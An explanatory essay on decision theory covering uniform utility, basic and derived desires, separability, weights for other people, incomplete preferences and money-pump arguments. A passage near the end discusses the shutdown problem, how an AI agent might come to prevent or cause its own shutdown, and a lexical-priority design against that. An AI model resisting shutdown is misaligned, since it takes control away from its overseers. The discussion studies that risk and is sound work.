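Schwarz says that a proposition has uniform utility if the agent does not care how it comes true, so that every more specific version of it has the same utility. If a man's only basic desire were to be free from pain, and pain were all or nothing, "I am in pain" would have uniform utility for him. If he also wanted other people to admire him, it would not, because he would prefer being in pain and admired to being in pain and not admired.

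With these two basic desires, there are four combinations of pain and admiration, and each has uniform utility. Schwarz calls them the man's concerns. A concern is a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. Exactly one of an agent's concerns is true in any state, and if we have a complete list of attributes, specifying a level for each of them is enough to settle which one. The agent's intrinsic utility function is the utility function restricted to concerns. Schwarz gives this example:

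| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 1 | −5 |
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |

The man prefers being free from pain in both columns, so by the definition he cares negatively about pain. But suppose he is 90 per cent confident that people admire him if he is in pain, and only 5 per cent confident that they do if he isn't. Then:

- "I am in pain" has utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.
- "I am free from pain" has utility 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.25.

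So he would rather learn that he is in pain. The order reverses because the average for pain gives most weight to being admired, while the average for no pain gives most weight to not being admired. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It occurs here only because he thinks admiration is much less likely without pain. "I am in pain" can never have a utility above 1, so if he thought he had a 20 per cent chance or more of being admired without pain, learning that he was in pain would not be better news, however likely he thought admiration was with pain.

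Whether he should then try to be in pain depends on why he connects pain with admiration. Suppose he is waking up after a car accident and can't remember whether he pulled a child out of the fire. If he did, he probably has painful burns and everyone admires him. He would be glad to notice some pain, because it would be evidence of the rescue. But if a nurse offered him a painkiller, he should take it, because the drug can't change what he did, and it improves his situation by 4 units if people admire him and by 5 if they don't.

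But if the pain itself won the runner admiration, for instance because spectators admire only runners who visibly suffer, he might choose pain as a means. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, draw a similar distinction between the desirability of a state of affairs and the choice-worthiness of an action that may bring it about. The burned man finds pain desirable in the sense that it is welcome news. The runner also finds it worth choosing, and both men care about avoiding it.

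### Hume's claim that basic desires are independent of belief

Hume held that beliefs and desires are independent, even in a perfectly rational agent. Two people could agree completely about what the world is like and disagree about what they want it to be like. Jeffrey's axiom seems to contradict this, because we can calculate an agent's credences from its utilities. Let T be a tautology, such as "I am in pain or I am not". By the axiom, U(T) is the average of U(A) and U(not-A), weighted by the agent's credence in each. Solving for the credence in A gives

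Cr(A) = (U(T) − U(not-A)) / (U(A) − U(not-A))

as long as A and not-A have different utilities. If the man's utilities are 0.4 for pain, 0.25 for no pain and 0.28 for the tautology, his credence that he is in pain must be 0.03/0.15, or 20 per cent.

Schwarz replies that Hume's claim was about basic desires. Each of the three utilities in the calculation is an average over concerns, weighted by the man's credences, which is why the credences can be recovered from them. The four numbers in the table don't reveal his credences, since a man who thinks nobody admires sufferers could have the same table, and so could a man who is sure he feels fine. Jeffrey's axiom doesn't constrain the table, because no concern is a disjunction of other concerns, so any intrinsic utility function can go with any credences.

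The formula also requires more than a preference ranking. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences do not determine a single probability function (Steele and Stefánsson 2020, *Notes to Decision Theory*). His theory lacks lotteries with known probabilities, which fixed the neighbour's utilities in the ridge example. Someone who knew only how a person ranked propositions could often explain the ranking with several different pairs of credences and utilities.

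In an exercise by Schwarz, a person wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it when she hears that Bob will be there, and wants it again when she hears that there will be free beer. Suppose that staying at home has utility 0 for her, an evening with her friends adds 3, Bob's presence subtracts 5 and free beer adds 4. If she initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob will be there and a 10 per cent chance of free beer, the invitation has utility 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.9. When she becomes certain that Bob will be there, it falls to −1.6, and when she also becomes certain of the beer, it rises to 2. Her desire for the invitation changed twice, but her attitudes to her friends, Bob and beer stayed the same.

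As an agent becomes certain that a proposition is true, the proposition's utility approaches that of the tautology, because learning that it is true would tell the agent almost nothing new. Bradley and Stefánsson trace this idea to Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they do not already have. In this sense, a woman who is certain that her headache has gone no longer desires to be free of it. She still cares about being free of it, because she ranks states without headaches above otherwise identical states with them.

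By convention, Jeffrey gave the tautology a utility of 0, and on that scale even the numbers for concerns change with belief. If the man is 20 per cent confident that he is in pain, we have to subtract 0.28 from every entry in his table to bring the tautology to 0. If he becomes certain, we have to subtract 0.4. But this lowers all four entries by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Since the position of zero is arbitrary, the man's basic desires have not changed.

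### Whether facts can count against a basic desire

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, allowed that a desire can be unreasonable in two ways. It may depend on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases he blamed the judgement, not the desire. If he wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and someone convinces him that it doesn't, he stops wanting it. Hubin adds that only derived desires can go wrong in these ways. For example, a desire to wear a garlic necklace may be irrational if it comes from an irrational belief in vampires.

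Hubin accepts most of Hume's position but not Hume's argument for it, which seems to assume that irrationality always lies in a belief. A gambler who wants only to win as much as possible might know that each spin of the wheel is independent of the last, but bet as though it were not. His beliefs are correct, but his action is irrational because it serves his desires badly. The example therefore gives no reason to criticise a basic desire.

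Richard Brandt counted even a basic desire as irrational if it would not survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts. Hubin's counterexample is someone who wants tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he kept picturing where it comes from. Hubin sees no reason why this should make it irrational for the person to eat tripe while he still wants it. The example also shows that thinking about facts can make a basic desire disappear. Hume could accept this, since he denied only that a belief could make the desire contrary to reason.

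Some of Hume's opponents think that beliefs about what is good are an exception, because a rational person who believes something is good must also desire it. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis set out to defend Hume against one such view. He stated the view as an equation in which a rational agent's utility for A, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals its credence that A is good. Lewis assumed that learning that A is true does not change A's utility. So if the equation holds both before and after the agent learns this, its credence that A is good cannot change either. "A" and "A is good" must therefore always be probabilistically independent for the agent.

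But ordinary learning can destroy that independence. Suppose that "A" and "A is good" each have credence 1/2 and are independent, so the four combinations have credence 1/4 each. The agent then learns that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, with credence 1/3 each. The agent's credence that A is good is now 2/3, but only 1/2 conditional on A. Lewis concluded that the equation cannot be a requirement of rationality.

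Bradley and Stefánsson object to Lewis's assumption because, in Jeffrey's theory, learning A generally changes A's utility to that of the tautology. They reject the simple equation for other reasons, but defend a version in which desire matches the expected degree of goodness. Broome (1991) had argued in *Desire, belief and expectation* that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept such a principle. A follower of Hume can read "good" as "satisfying my desires", and the principle then doesn't require a rational person to have any particular basic desires. Hume could therefore still be right even if desire always matches expected goodness.

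### Means that become ends

People sometimes come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. Hubin imagines a woman who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps, whether or not she is thirsty. He counts this desire as basic because it no longer depends on her other desires, even though her earlier desire for water explains how she acquired it.

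A habit is different, because the desire behind it is still derived. Someone may reach for the tap without thinking about water and stop as soon as she remembers that the plumber has shut off the supply. She had merely stopped going through the reasoning. Yudkowsky thinks instrumental values mostly work like this. Treating getting into the car as a goal saves the effort of working out each time why one wants to. But nobody who needs to get to the supermarket would get into the car by ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

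Other things are both means and ends. Suppose the neighbour likes the forest on the ridge for its own sake and also believes that it keeps her cellar dry. The forest itself is worth 3 units to her, a dry cellar is worth 10, and the two values add up. She thinks her cellar has a 90 per cent chance of staying dry with the forest and a 50 per cent chance without it. "The ridge is wooded" then has utility 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 and "the ridge is bare" has utility 0.5 × 10 = 5, a difference of 7. If a hydrologist convinces her that the cellar has a 50 per cent chance either way, the difference shrinks to 3. Her desire for the forest was therefore part basic and part derived, and only the derived part depended on her belief that the forest helps keep the cellar dry.

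A desire can also survive the loss of one reason without being even partly basic. Hume's man may want health both because sickness hurts and because he needs it for his job. If he retires, he still wants to be healthy, but only to avoid pain. To find out whether someone wants a thing for its own sake, we have to remove every further reason at once. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, suggests doing this with thought experiments. Biodiversity may matter to people because it supports stable ecosystems, scientific knowledge or human wellbeing, so he asks about a rare species of rodent that has no effect on any of these. Someone who still wants the species to survive seems to value biodiversity itself. The test is imperfect because people may still suspect that the rodent is useful, even though the example stipulates that it isn't.

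Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, argues that even a non-instrumental desire can rest on a mistake. He describes a woman who longs to travel abroad, partly because she expects to like the food, which she then hates. One can answer, as with Hume's fruit, that she wanted food she would enjoy, so her desire for foreign food was derived. This answer doesn't work for all of Pollock's cases. The smell of a dish full of garlic may give someone an overwhelming desire to eat it, even though he knows it won't taste as good as it smells and will upset his stomach. His desire doesn't depend on expecting to enjoy the dish. If it doesn't derive from some other desire either, it is basic by Hubin's definition, though he may wish he didn't have it.

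The gardener cares positively about birds when the list is trees and birds, but negatively when the list is birds and the total number of trees and birds. We can't tell from her concerns which list is right, because both lists give the same concerns and the same intrinsic utility function. But we can ask her why she would rather not have another bird when the total stays the same. She will presumably answer that she would have one fewer tree, and if asked why she wants trees, she may have nothing to add. Her aversion to birds on the second list is therefore derived, and her liking for trees is basic.

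That answer depends on a fact about her psychology that her preferences alone do not reveal. Pollock's theory of how people store values suggests what that fact might be. He calculates that even 300 yes-or-no features would yield about 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many for anyone to remember a ranking of them. People must therefore store values for a few features and compute the rest. This gardener might store a value for trees and a value for birds, while another with the same preferences stores a positive value for the total and a negative one for birds. The two gardeners could then want different things for their own sake, and a definition of caring that mentions only preferences would not distinguish them.

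## How much an agent cares: weights, trade-offs and missing comparisons

The gardener with utility 2*t* + *b* wants more trees and more birds, but a new pond might bring birds and take the place of a tree. She would give up one tree for three more birds but not for one, and she is indifferent at two. Her exchange rate is two birds per tree, which measures how much she cares about trees compared with birds.

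We can find the rate from her ranking of gardens, without any lotteries. The rate depends on the units. If we count birds in flocks of ten, she would give up five trees for one more flock. So asking whether she cares more about trees or about birds makes little sense until we say how many of each we mean. The rate compares only her own concerns, and comparing her concern for trees with someone else's is a separate problem.

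An agent's exchange rate between two things can change as she gets more of one of them. If the gardener's utility from *t* trees and *b* birds is *t*(4 − *t*) + *b*, her first tree is worth three birds to her, her second is worth one, and she would give up a bird to get rid of a third.

### Adding up pros and cons

In *Separability*, a chapter of his lecture notes, Schwarz asks when the value of a state is the sum of its pros and cons. He imagines someone looking for a flat who cares only about size, location and rent. She might give a "subvalue" of 1 to 40 square metres, 2 to a central location and −1 to a rent of £500, so a flat with all three has a value of 2. Her preferences are additive if we can assign a number to every size, location and rent so that the totals rank the flats as she does. We don't need a separate weight for each attribute, because the subvalue of a size can include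 how important size is to her compared with rent.

Subvalues don't depend on beliefs, unlike the utilities of most propositions. If a renter can afford £600 a month, a rent of £300 has a high subvalue for her. But she may be sorry to learn that her next flat will cost £300, because she expects such a cheap flat to be tiny or far from town.

Additive preferences are also much easier to store. If someone has basic desires about ten independent yes-or-no propositions, there are 1,024 combinations to evaluate. With additive preferences, ten numbers are enough, one for each proposition, if a false proposition counts as 0. Pollock's 300 features would need 300 numbers instead of 10⁹⁰.

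Whether preferences are additive depends on separability, of which Schwarz distinguishes a weak and a strong form. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two states that differ in one attribute never depends on the levels of the other attributes. Someone who prefers a lower rent whatever the size and location meets this condition for rent. An agent that cares positively or negatively about every attribute on a complete list therefore has weakly separable preferences.

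Preferences are strongly separable if the attributes on which states match never affect their ranking, even when the states differ in several other attributes. Suppose the flat-hunter prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. Her preferences can still be weakly separable, because the two flats differ in both size and location, and weak separability only concerns states that differ in one attribute. But they are not strongly separable, because how much space she would give up to live at the beach depends on the rent.

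Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, under certain conditions, preferences have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable. The theorem assumes that the preferences are complete and transitive, that at least three attributes matter to the agent, that attributes vary smoothly, as rent does, and that tiny changes to two states never reverse a strict preference between them. Additivity implies strong separability because, if the value of a flat is a sum, two flats with the same rent have the same number for rent in their totals, and it cancels when they are compared. Proving the converse takes serious mathematics, which Schwarz leaves out.

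If there are enough possible states, the additive function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point. Schwarz sees this as a second reply to the ordinalists, one that does not use lotteries. But the function's numbers may differ from those derived from lotteries, which may also reflect a dislike of gambling.

### When only two things matter

Debreu's theorem needs a different condition if the agent cares about only two attributes. Holding one fixed leaves only one to compare, so strong separability is equivalent to weak separability, which is not enough for the theorem to hold.

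Imagine a gardener who gets 1 unit of utility from each tree, 1 from each bird and 1 more from each tree that has a bird of its own. She always wants more trees and more birds. The table shows her utility for six gardens.

| Trees | Birds | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

She is indifferent between the two gardens with utility 3 and between the two with utility 7. Suppose we could represent this ranking by adding a subvalue for trees to a subvalue for birds. Then no trees plus three birds would equal one tree plus one bird, and one tree plus five birds would equal two trees plus three birds. Adding these equations and cancelling what appears on both sides, we get that no trees plus five birds equals two trees plus one bird. But she prefers the garden with no trees and five birds, so no such subvalues exist.

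She violates the condition called double cancellation. It concerns three levels of one attribute, A₁, A₂ and A₃, and three levels of the other, B₁, B₂ and B₃. If (A₁, B₁) is at least as good as (A₂, B₂), and (A₂, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₁), then (A₁, B₃) must be at least as good as (A₃, B₂).

A formula without a plus sign can still represent additive preferences. For gardens with at least one tree and one bird, the gardener's utility *t* × *b* gives the same ranking as the sum log *t* + log *b*.

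### When the parts do not add up

Schwarz suggests that separability is a condition on how we identify basic desires. If someone has a basic desire for happiness, we would expect her to prefer more happiness whenever everything else she cares about stays the same. If she doesn't, our list of what she cares about is missing something. He doesn't claim that a rational agent must have separable preferences over every such list.

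He gives the example of someone who likes wine now and then but not every day. Whether she wants wine on Thursday depends on whether she had it on Wednesday, so a list with one entry for each day is not separable. Similarly, someone who prefers steady pleasure to wild swings has a further basic desire for steadiness, which a list of daily pleasures leaves out.

A preference for equality can violate even weak separability. In one of Schwarz's exercises, a person cares only about how much pleasure she and three friends have, and she prefers states in which they all have the same amount. She prefers (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), so she wants the last friend to have 2 rather than 8 when the others have 2. But she prefers (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2), so she wants that friend to have 8 rather than 2 when the others have 8.

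Schwarz suggests adding equality to the list. For instance, the value of a state could be the friends' total pleasure minus twice the gap between the happiest and the least happy. The four states then have values of 8, 2, 32 and 14, which fits her preferences. However, equality can't change unless at least one of the four levels of pleasure changes, so we can't test her desire for equality by varying it alone. Debreu's theorem also no longer applies, because it assumes that the levels of different attributes can be combined freely.

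The suggestion also becomes trivial if we may add an item for every troublesome combination. So a failure of separability gives us a reason to look for another basic desire, but we need further evidence that she has it. Evidence of a basic desire for equality might be that she also wants her friends to share money and housework equally. The diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish probably prefers those pairings because they make the meal taste good, not because of a basic desire for matching.

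G. E. Moore thought that the value of a whole often differs from the sum of the values of its parts, and in *Principia Ethica* (1903) he called such wholes organic unities. His best-known example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and mere awareness each have little value, but that the two together have a great deal. Moore was writing about objective value, but an agent's preferences can have the same structure.

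Suppose a woman values an unseen dull valley at 0, an unseen beautiful valley at 1, an observer in a dull valley at 1, and an observer in a beautiful valley at 10. The order of these states is compatible with additivity, because values of 0, 1, 1 and 2 would give the same order. To show that her values aren't additive, we need something else she can trade against beauty. If a day of comfort is worth 1 unit to her in every case, she would give up one day to make an unseen valley beautiful, but nine days if the valley had an observer in it. Her exchange rate between beauty and comfort depends on whether there is an observer, so strong separability fails.

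Moore's view of punishment also violates weak separability. He thought pain is bad, but that a state in which a wicked person suffers for a crime may be less bad than one in which that person goes unpunished. Someone who agrees with him will prefer less pain for the innocent and, up to a point, more pain for the guilty.

Moore himself still used a kind of addition. He distinguished the value a thing has "as a whole" from its value "on the whole", which includes the values of its parts. In the valley example, the parts contribute 1 each and their combination contributes 8, for a total of 10. Schwarz could reach the same total by adding a basic desire that beauty be seen. As with the gardener's two lists, we can't tell from the agent's preferences alone whether she has this desire.

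### Weights for other people

The attributes an agent cares about can include how well other people's lives go. Kaarel Hänni's *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* sets out a simple additive model of this. If *x*ⱼ is person *j*'s welfare, then agent *i*'s utility is

*u*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

where the weight *w*ᵢⱼ is how much *i* cares about *j*. Hänni sets each agent's weight for itself to 1. An agent with a weight of 0 for everyone else is completely selfish, and one with a weight of 1 for everyone is completely altruistic. He imagines a mother who gives her partner and each of her children a weight of 1/2 and every stranger a weight of 1/10,000.

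Only the ratios between the weights have meaning, because multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The mother's weight of 1/2 for her child, compared with 1 for herself, means she is indifferent between one unit of welfare for herself and two units for the child. The model therefore needs a common scale for different people's welfare. Hänni suggests several ways to estimate this scale but does not define it precisely.

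A weight applies to each unit of welfare, not to a whole person. Hänni points out that a grandfather may give his grandchild a weight below 1 and still sacrifice his life for the child. If he has five good years left, the child has seventy, and he gives the child a weight of 1/2, then the child's remaining years are worth 35 to him and his own are worth 5.

Hänni uses the model to explain how someone can refuse to give to charity but support a law that makes everyone give. Suppose a country has ten million rich people, and ten million poor people live outside it. Each rich person has 100 times as much money as each poor person, and welfare is the logarithm of wealth. If 100 dollars is a small part of anyone's wealth, a rich person who gives that amount to a poor person loses 1 unit of welfare, as we can define the unit, and the poor person gains about 100. A rich agent who gives everyone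 else the same weight *w* compares each of two schemes with nobody donating.

- If she alone gives 100 dollars to one poor person, her utility changes by −1 + 100*w*. She prefers no gift if *w* is below 1/100.
- If a law takes 100 dollars from every rich person for the poor, she loses 1 unit, the other 9,999,999 rich people lose 1 unit each, and ten million poor people gain 100 units each. Her utility changes by −1 + 990,000,001*w*, so she prefers no law only if *w* is below about one in a billion.

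An agent with a weight of 1/1,000 loses 0.9 units of utility by giving alone but gains about 990,000 from the law. Her own sacrifice is the same in both cases, but the law multiplies the benefit by ten million. So refusing to give alone shows only that her weight for a poor stranger is below 1/100, and does not make her support for the law insincere. Hänni guesses that many reasonable people have weights between the two thresholds, 10⁻⁹ < *w* < 10⁻². (His primer prints the range as 10⁻² < *w* ≤ 10⁻⁹, which no number satisfies.) He adds that the comparison leaves out the costs of taxation and government inefficiency, which could favour private giving.

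Agents who care about others can also agree on something that lowers total welfare. Hänni imagines two parents who share the cost of an expensive toy. The child gains 10 units and each parent loses 9. If each parent gives the child a weight of 1 and the other parent a weight of 0, each parent's utility rises by 1, because it leaves out the other parent's loss. Everyone is in favour of buying the toy, but total welfare falls by 8.

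Because the model is additive, it can't represent someone who wants her friends to be equally happy. Hänni thinks Harsanyi's theorem strongly supports the additive form. Schwarz explains that Harsanyi assumes a kind of separability between people, because he requires one state to be better than another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. A person who values equality for its own sake can reject that premise. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, since each person's utilities have an arbitrary unit.

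Hänni extends the model to time by treating a person as a series of short-lived agents. Caring less about next year's pleasure than today's then means giving a lower weight to one's later self. Schwarz describes the special case in which the weight falls by the same factor each day. A unit of pleasure might then count half as much tomorrow and a quarter as much the day after. Many people's weights don't follow this pattern. Someone may prefer £100 today to £105 tomorrow, but £105 in 11 days to £100 in 10. If her preferences about "today" and "tomorrow" stay the same, she will prefer the £100 when the tenth day comes, contrary to her earlier preference.

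### Agents without an exchange rate

So far, each agent has had a definite exchange rate, even if it varied from state to state. But people often can't say how much of one thing they would give up for another. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If she still prefers neither after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley and others call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

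We can model such an agent with more than one utility function. Suppose the neighbour cares about hectares of forest, *f*, and village concerts, *m*, but cannot decide between 2*f* + *m* and *f* + 2*m*. She considers one state at least as good as another if both functions give it at least as high a number.

| Forest and concerts | 2*f* + *m* | *f* + 2*m* |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 7 | 5 |
| (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
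| (5, 1) | 11 | 7 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | 7 |

She doesn't rank (3, 1) against (1, 3), because each function ranks a different one higher. Adding a hectare to get (4, 1) still doesn't let her rank it against (1, 3), although both functions rank (4, 1) above (3, 1). With (5, 1), one function gives the forest a higher value than (1, 3) and the other gives them equal values, so she prefers (5, 1). In general, if we allow fractions, she will give up a hectare for two or more concerts but not for half a concert or less. Her exchange rate is a range instead of a number, and between those limits she has no preference either way.

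She still cares positively about forests, because both functions rise with *f* whatever *m* is. So the definition of caring works without a complete ranking. But the account of value has to change, because she has no single utility function. To give a state's value for her, we have to give its place in each function in the set.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens argue in *Small amendment arguments* (2025) that arguments like the one about the extra dollar need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the agent's preferences are complete. The neighbour example also shows why. If her preferences were complete, her lack of a preference between (3, 1) and (1, 3) would have to be indifference. Since she prefers (4, 1) to (3, 1), she would then have to prefer (4, 1) to (1, 3), but she doesn't. If her preferences are incomplete, there is no contradiction.

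Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler also argued that rationality does not require completeness. The paper gives several reasons why someone might fail to compare two things, including unclear descriptions and a lack of time to work out the answer. A person who fails for these reasons might still reach a ranking if she thought about it. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson says that such a ranking would be enough for completeness. He compares this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing every sum in advance. The neighbour, however, has no ranking of (4, 1) and (1, 3) even after she has finished thinking.

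Forcing people to choose can hide such gaps. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting those people say they cannot compare the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices, since she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow.

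### Lotteries without a complete ranking

In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved a general result that covers the neighbour's two functions. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except completeness, and the set of prizes meets a technical condition, then there is a set of utility functions such that the agent considers one lottery at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. When the set needs only one function, the result reduces to the original von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

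The set is unique only in a limited sense. We could add *f* + *m* to the neighbour's set without changing any of her preferences, because it is a third of the sum of the two functions already there and so agrees with them whenever they agree with each other. Adding a function such as 3*f* + *m* would change her preferences, because it would widen the range of exchange rates on which she has no view.

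Applying expected utility to each function can lead the neighbour to prefer a gamble to a certain option, even though she prefers neither of the gamble's possible results to that option. Suppose she can have two hectares of forest and two concerts for certain, or toss a coin for either five hectares and no concerts or five concerts and no forest. Both functions give the certain option a utility of 6. On each function, one result of the toss has a utility of 10 and the other has a utility of 5, so the toss has an expected utility of 7.5 and she prefers it.

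Harvey Lederman argues in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) that this is a mistake. His principle of Negative Dominance says that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and he takes the conflict as a reason to look for a theory without independence. A defender of independence can reply that the toss is better under every set of weights the neighbour takes seriously for forests and concerts. That seems a good reason to take the toss if she is uncertain about the right weights, but it is less convincing if she thinks there are none.

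Ryan Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, starts from a related rule, the Never Worse Principle, that we shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than its alternative. The neighbour breaks this rule too by preferring the toss, because neither of its results is better than the certain option of two hectares and two concerts. Doody argues that any plausible theory that satisfies the rule will make agents with incomplete preferences violate transitivity, and that this is a more serious fault than incompleteness.

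### Absolute priority

Other agents have a complete ranking but no exchange rate, because nothing could make up for losing any of what they care about most. Suppose the neighbour always prefers the state with more forest, and considers concerts only when two states have exactly the same amount of forest. Forest then has lexical priority, so called because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties.

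If forest comes in whole hectares and there are never more than 99 concerts, then 100*f* + *m* represents her ranking of states. If both forest and music can vary smoothly, no assignment of real numbers to states can represent it. Each amount of forest would need its own interval of numbers to cover the different amounts of music, and the number line doesn't have room for that many separate intervals. Her preferences are strongly separable, so this case also shows why Debreu had to rule out sudden jumps in the ranking. We can still describe her values with pairs of numbers, comparing the second numbers only when the first are equal.

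Lexical priority leads to extreme choices when outcomes are uncertain. If she ranks lotteries by expected forest first, she will give up every concert for a one-in-a-billion chance of another square metre of trees. Two real options almost never have exactly the same expected forest, so music will hardly ever affect what she does. She still cares positively about music by the definition, so an agent can care about something that has almost no influence on its choices.

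Benavoli and colleagues apply this kind of priority to the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its work well. If obeying the instruction to shut down had only a finite weight, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh it. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority over the task, and make the value of shutting down depend on whether the person has asked for it.

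### Money pumps for incomplete preferences

The landowner in the earlier money pump lost money because her preferences were circular. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to similar losses, and that "coherence theorems" prove it. They conclude that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none establishes the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not losses. The Complete Class Theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

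The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions about how an agent should choose. The simplest one against incomplete preferences, which Thornley credits to Ruth Chang, applies to the neighbour with two utility functions. She has (4, 1), and a trader offers to swap it for (1, 3). She has no preference between them, so she may accept. The trader then offers (3, 1) for (1, 3), and again she may accept. If she accepts both offers, she loses a hectare and gains nothing, even though she knew about both in advance.

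However, she could have refused either trade without acting against her preferences. Gustafsson agrees that this makes the scheme a poor way to exploit her, because she might make only the first swap. He also argues that she should refuse the first trade as a precaution, because it might lead to something worse than (4, 1) and cannot lead to anything she prefers to (4, 1).

He then uses this precaution against her. Suppose she has eight hectares and one concert, written (8, 1), and knows she will get up to four offers in this order.

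1. She can take (7, 1) and stop.
2. If she refuses, she can take (6, 1) and stop.
3. If she refuses again, she can take (1, 8) and stop.
4. If she refuses that too, she can either take (1, 7) or keep (8, 1).

She would keep all she has if she refused every offer. But suppose she works backwards from the last offer. She has no preference between (1, 7) and (8, 1), so she might take either. At the third offer, refusing risks ending with (1, 7), which is worse than (1, 8), and can't lead to anything she prefers to (1, 8), so she follows the precaution and accepts. At the second offer, she is in effect choosing between (6, 1) and (1, 8), and again might take either. At the first offer, refusing risks (6, 1), which is worse than (7, 1), and can't lead to anything she prefers to (7, 1). So she accepts (7, 1) and gives up a hectare that she could have kept.

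Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she reaches the fourth offer, she has turned down (1, 8), so she will not take (1, 7), and she keeps (8, 1). She also will not take (6, 1) at the second offer, because she has turned down (7, 1). If she refuses the first offer, she therefore ends with either (1, 8) or (8, 1). (8, 1) is better than (7, 1), and (1, 8) is not worse, so she has no reason to accept the first offer.

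Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can work out what it will do later. He also claims that the policy protects the agent against every money pump for completeness.

The dispute is ultimately about whether options that are no longer available may affect a choice. Gustafsson assumes they may not. When the neighbour chooses between (1, 7) and (8, 1), she can no longer have (1, 8), and he thinks letting it influence her would be like committing the sunk cost fallacy. He accepts that a binding rule for breaking ties would block his argument, but such a rule conflicts with his assumption.

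The comparison with sunk costs seems too harsh. Someone who finishes a dull film because the ticket was expensive acts against her present preference for leaving. The neighbour's policy overrides none of her present preferences. It only settles choices that they leave open, and she has a good reason to follow it, since she will then never end up with less than she could have had. Gustafsson could still insist that a rational agent must judge each choice by the options that remain. But Thornley is arguing against a prediction about advanced AI systems, and nothing prevents a system from following a policy that protects it from loss and has no downside.

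His proof depends on strict preferences being transitive. If Doody is right, the strict preferences of an agent that has incomplete preferences and obeys the Never Worse Principle aren't transitive, so the proof doesn't cover that agent. This objection doesn't apply to the neighbour with two utility functions, because she breaks that principle and her preferences are transitive.

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so Thornley concludes that they also fail if the agent's preferences are incomplete. They may still work against an agent with a complete ranking, such as the neighbour who gives forest absolute priority. But she violates only continuity, and Gustafsson's argument for that axiom is not quite a money pump.

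## When a system can be said to have preferences at all

The neighbour and the gardener clearly prefer some things to others, but it is less clear whether a thermostat does. Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. We can write a utility function that is highest at 20 degrees and falls as the room gets warmer or colder, and the thermostat acts as an agent with that function would. If acting that way is enough to have preferences, then by the definition the thermostat cares negatively about the distance from 20 degrees.

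Whether a system has preferences depends on what makes a utility function true of it. Behaviourists, most of them economists, hold that a preference is just a pattern of choices. Mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that explains the choices. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds, roughly, that a system has whatever preferences the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. People who hold these views seldom disagree about whether a neighbour has preferences, but they do disagree about whether a thermostat has them.

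### Preference as choice

Hicks and Allen gave up cardinal utility but still thought of a preference as something in the consumer's mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". This approach is known as revealed preference. In its simplest version, an agent considers A at least as good as B if it ever picks A from a set of options that includes B. It strictly prefers A if, in addition, it never picks B when A is available.

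A thermostat easily qualifies as having preferences. Whenever one position of its switch would bring the room closer to 20 degrees than the other, the switch ends up in that position, so the thermostat prefers the room to be closer to 20.

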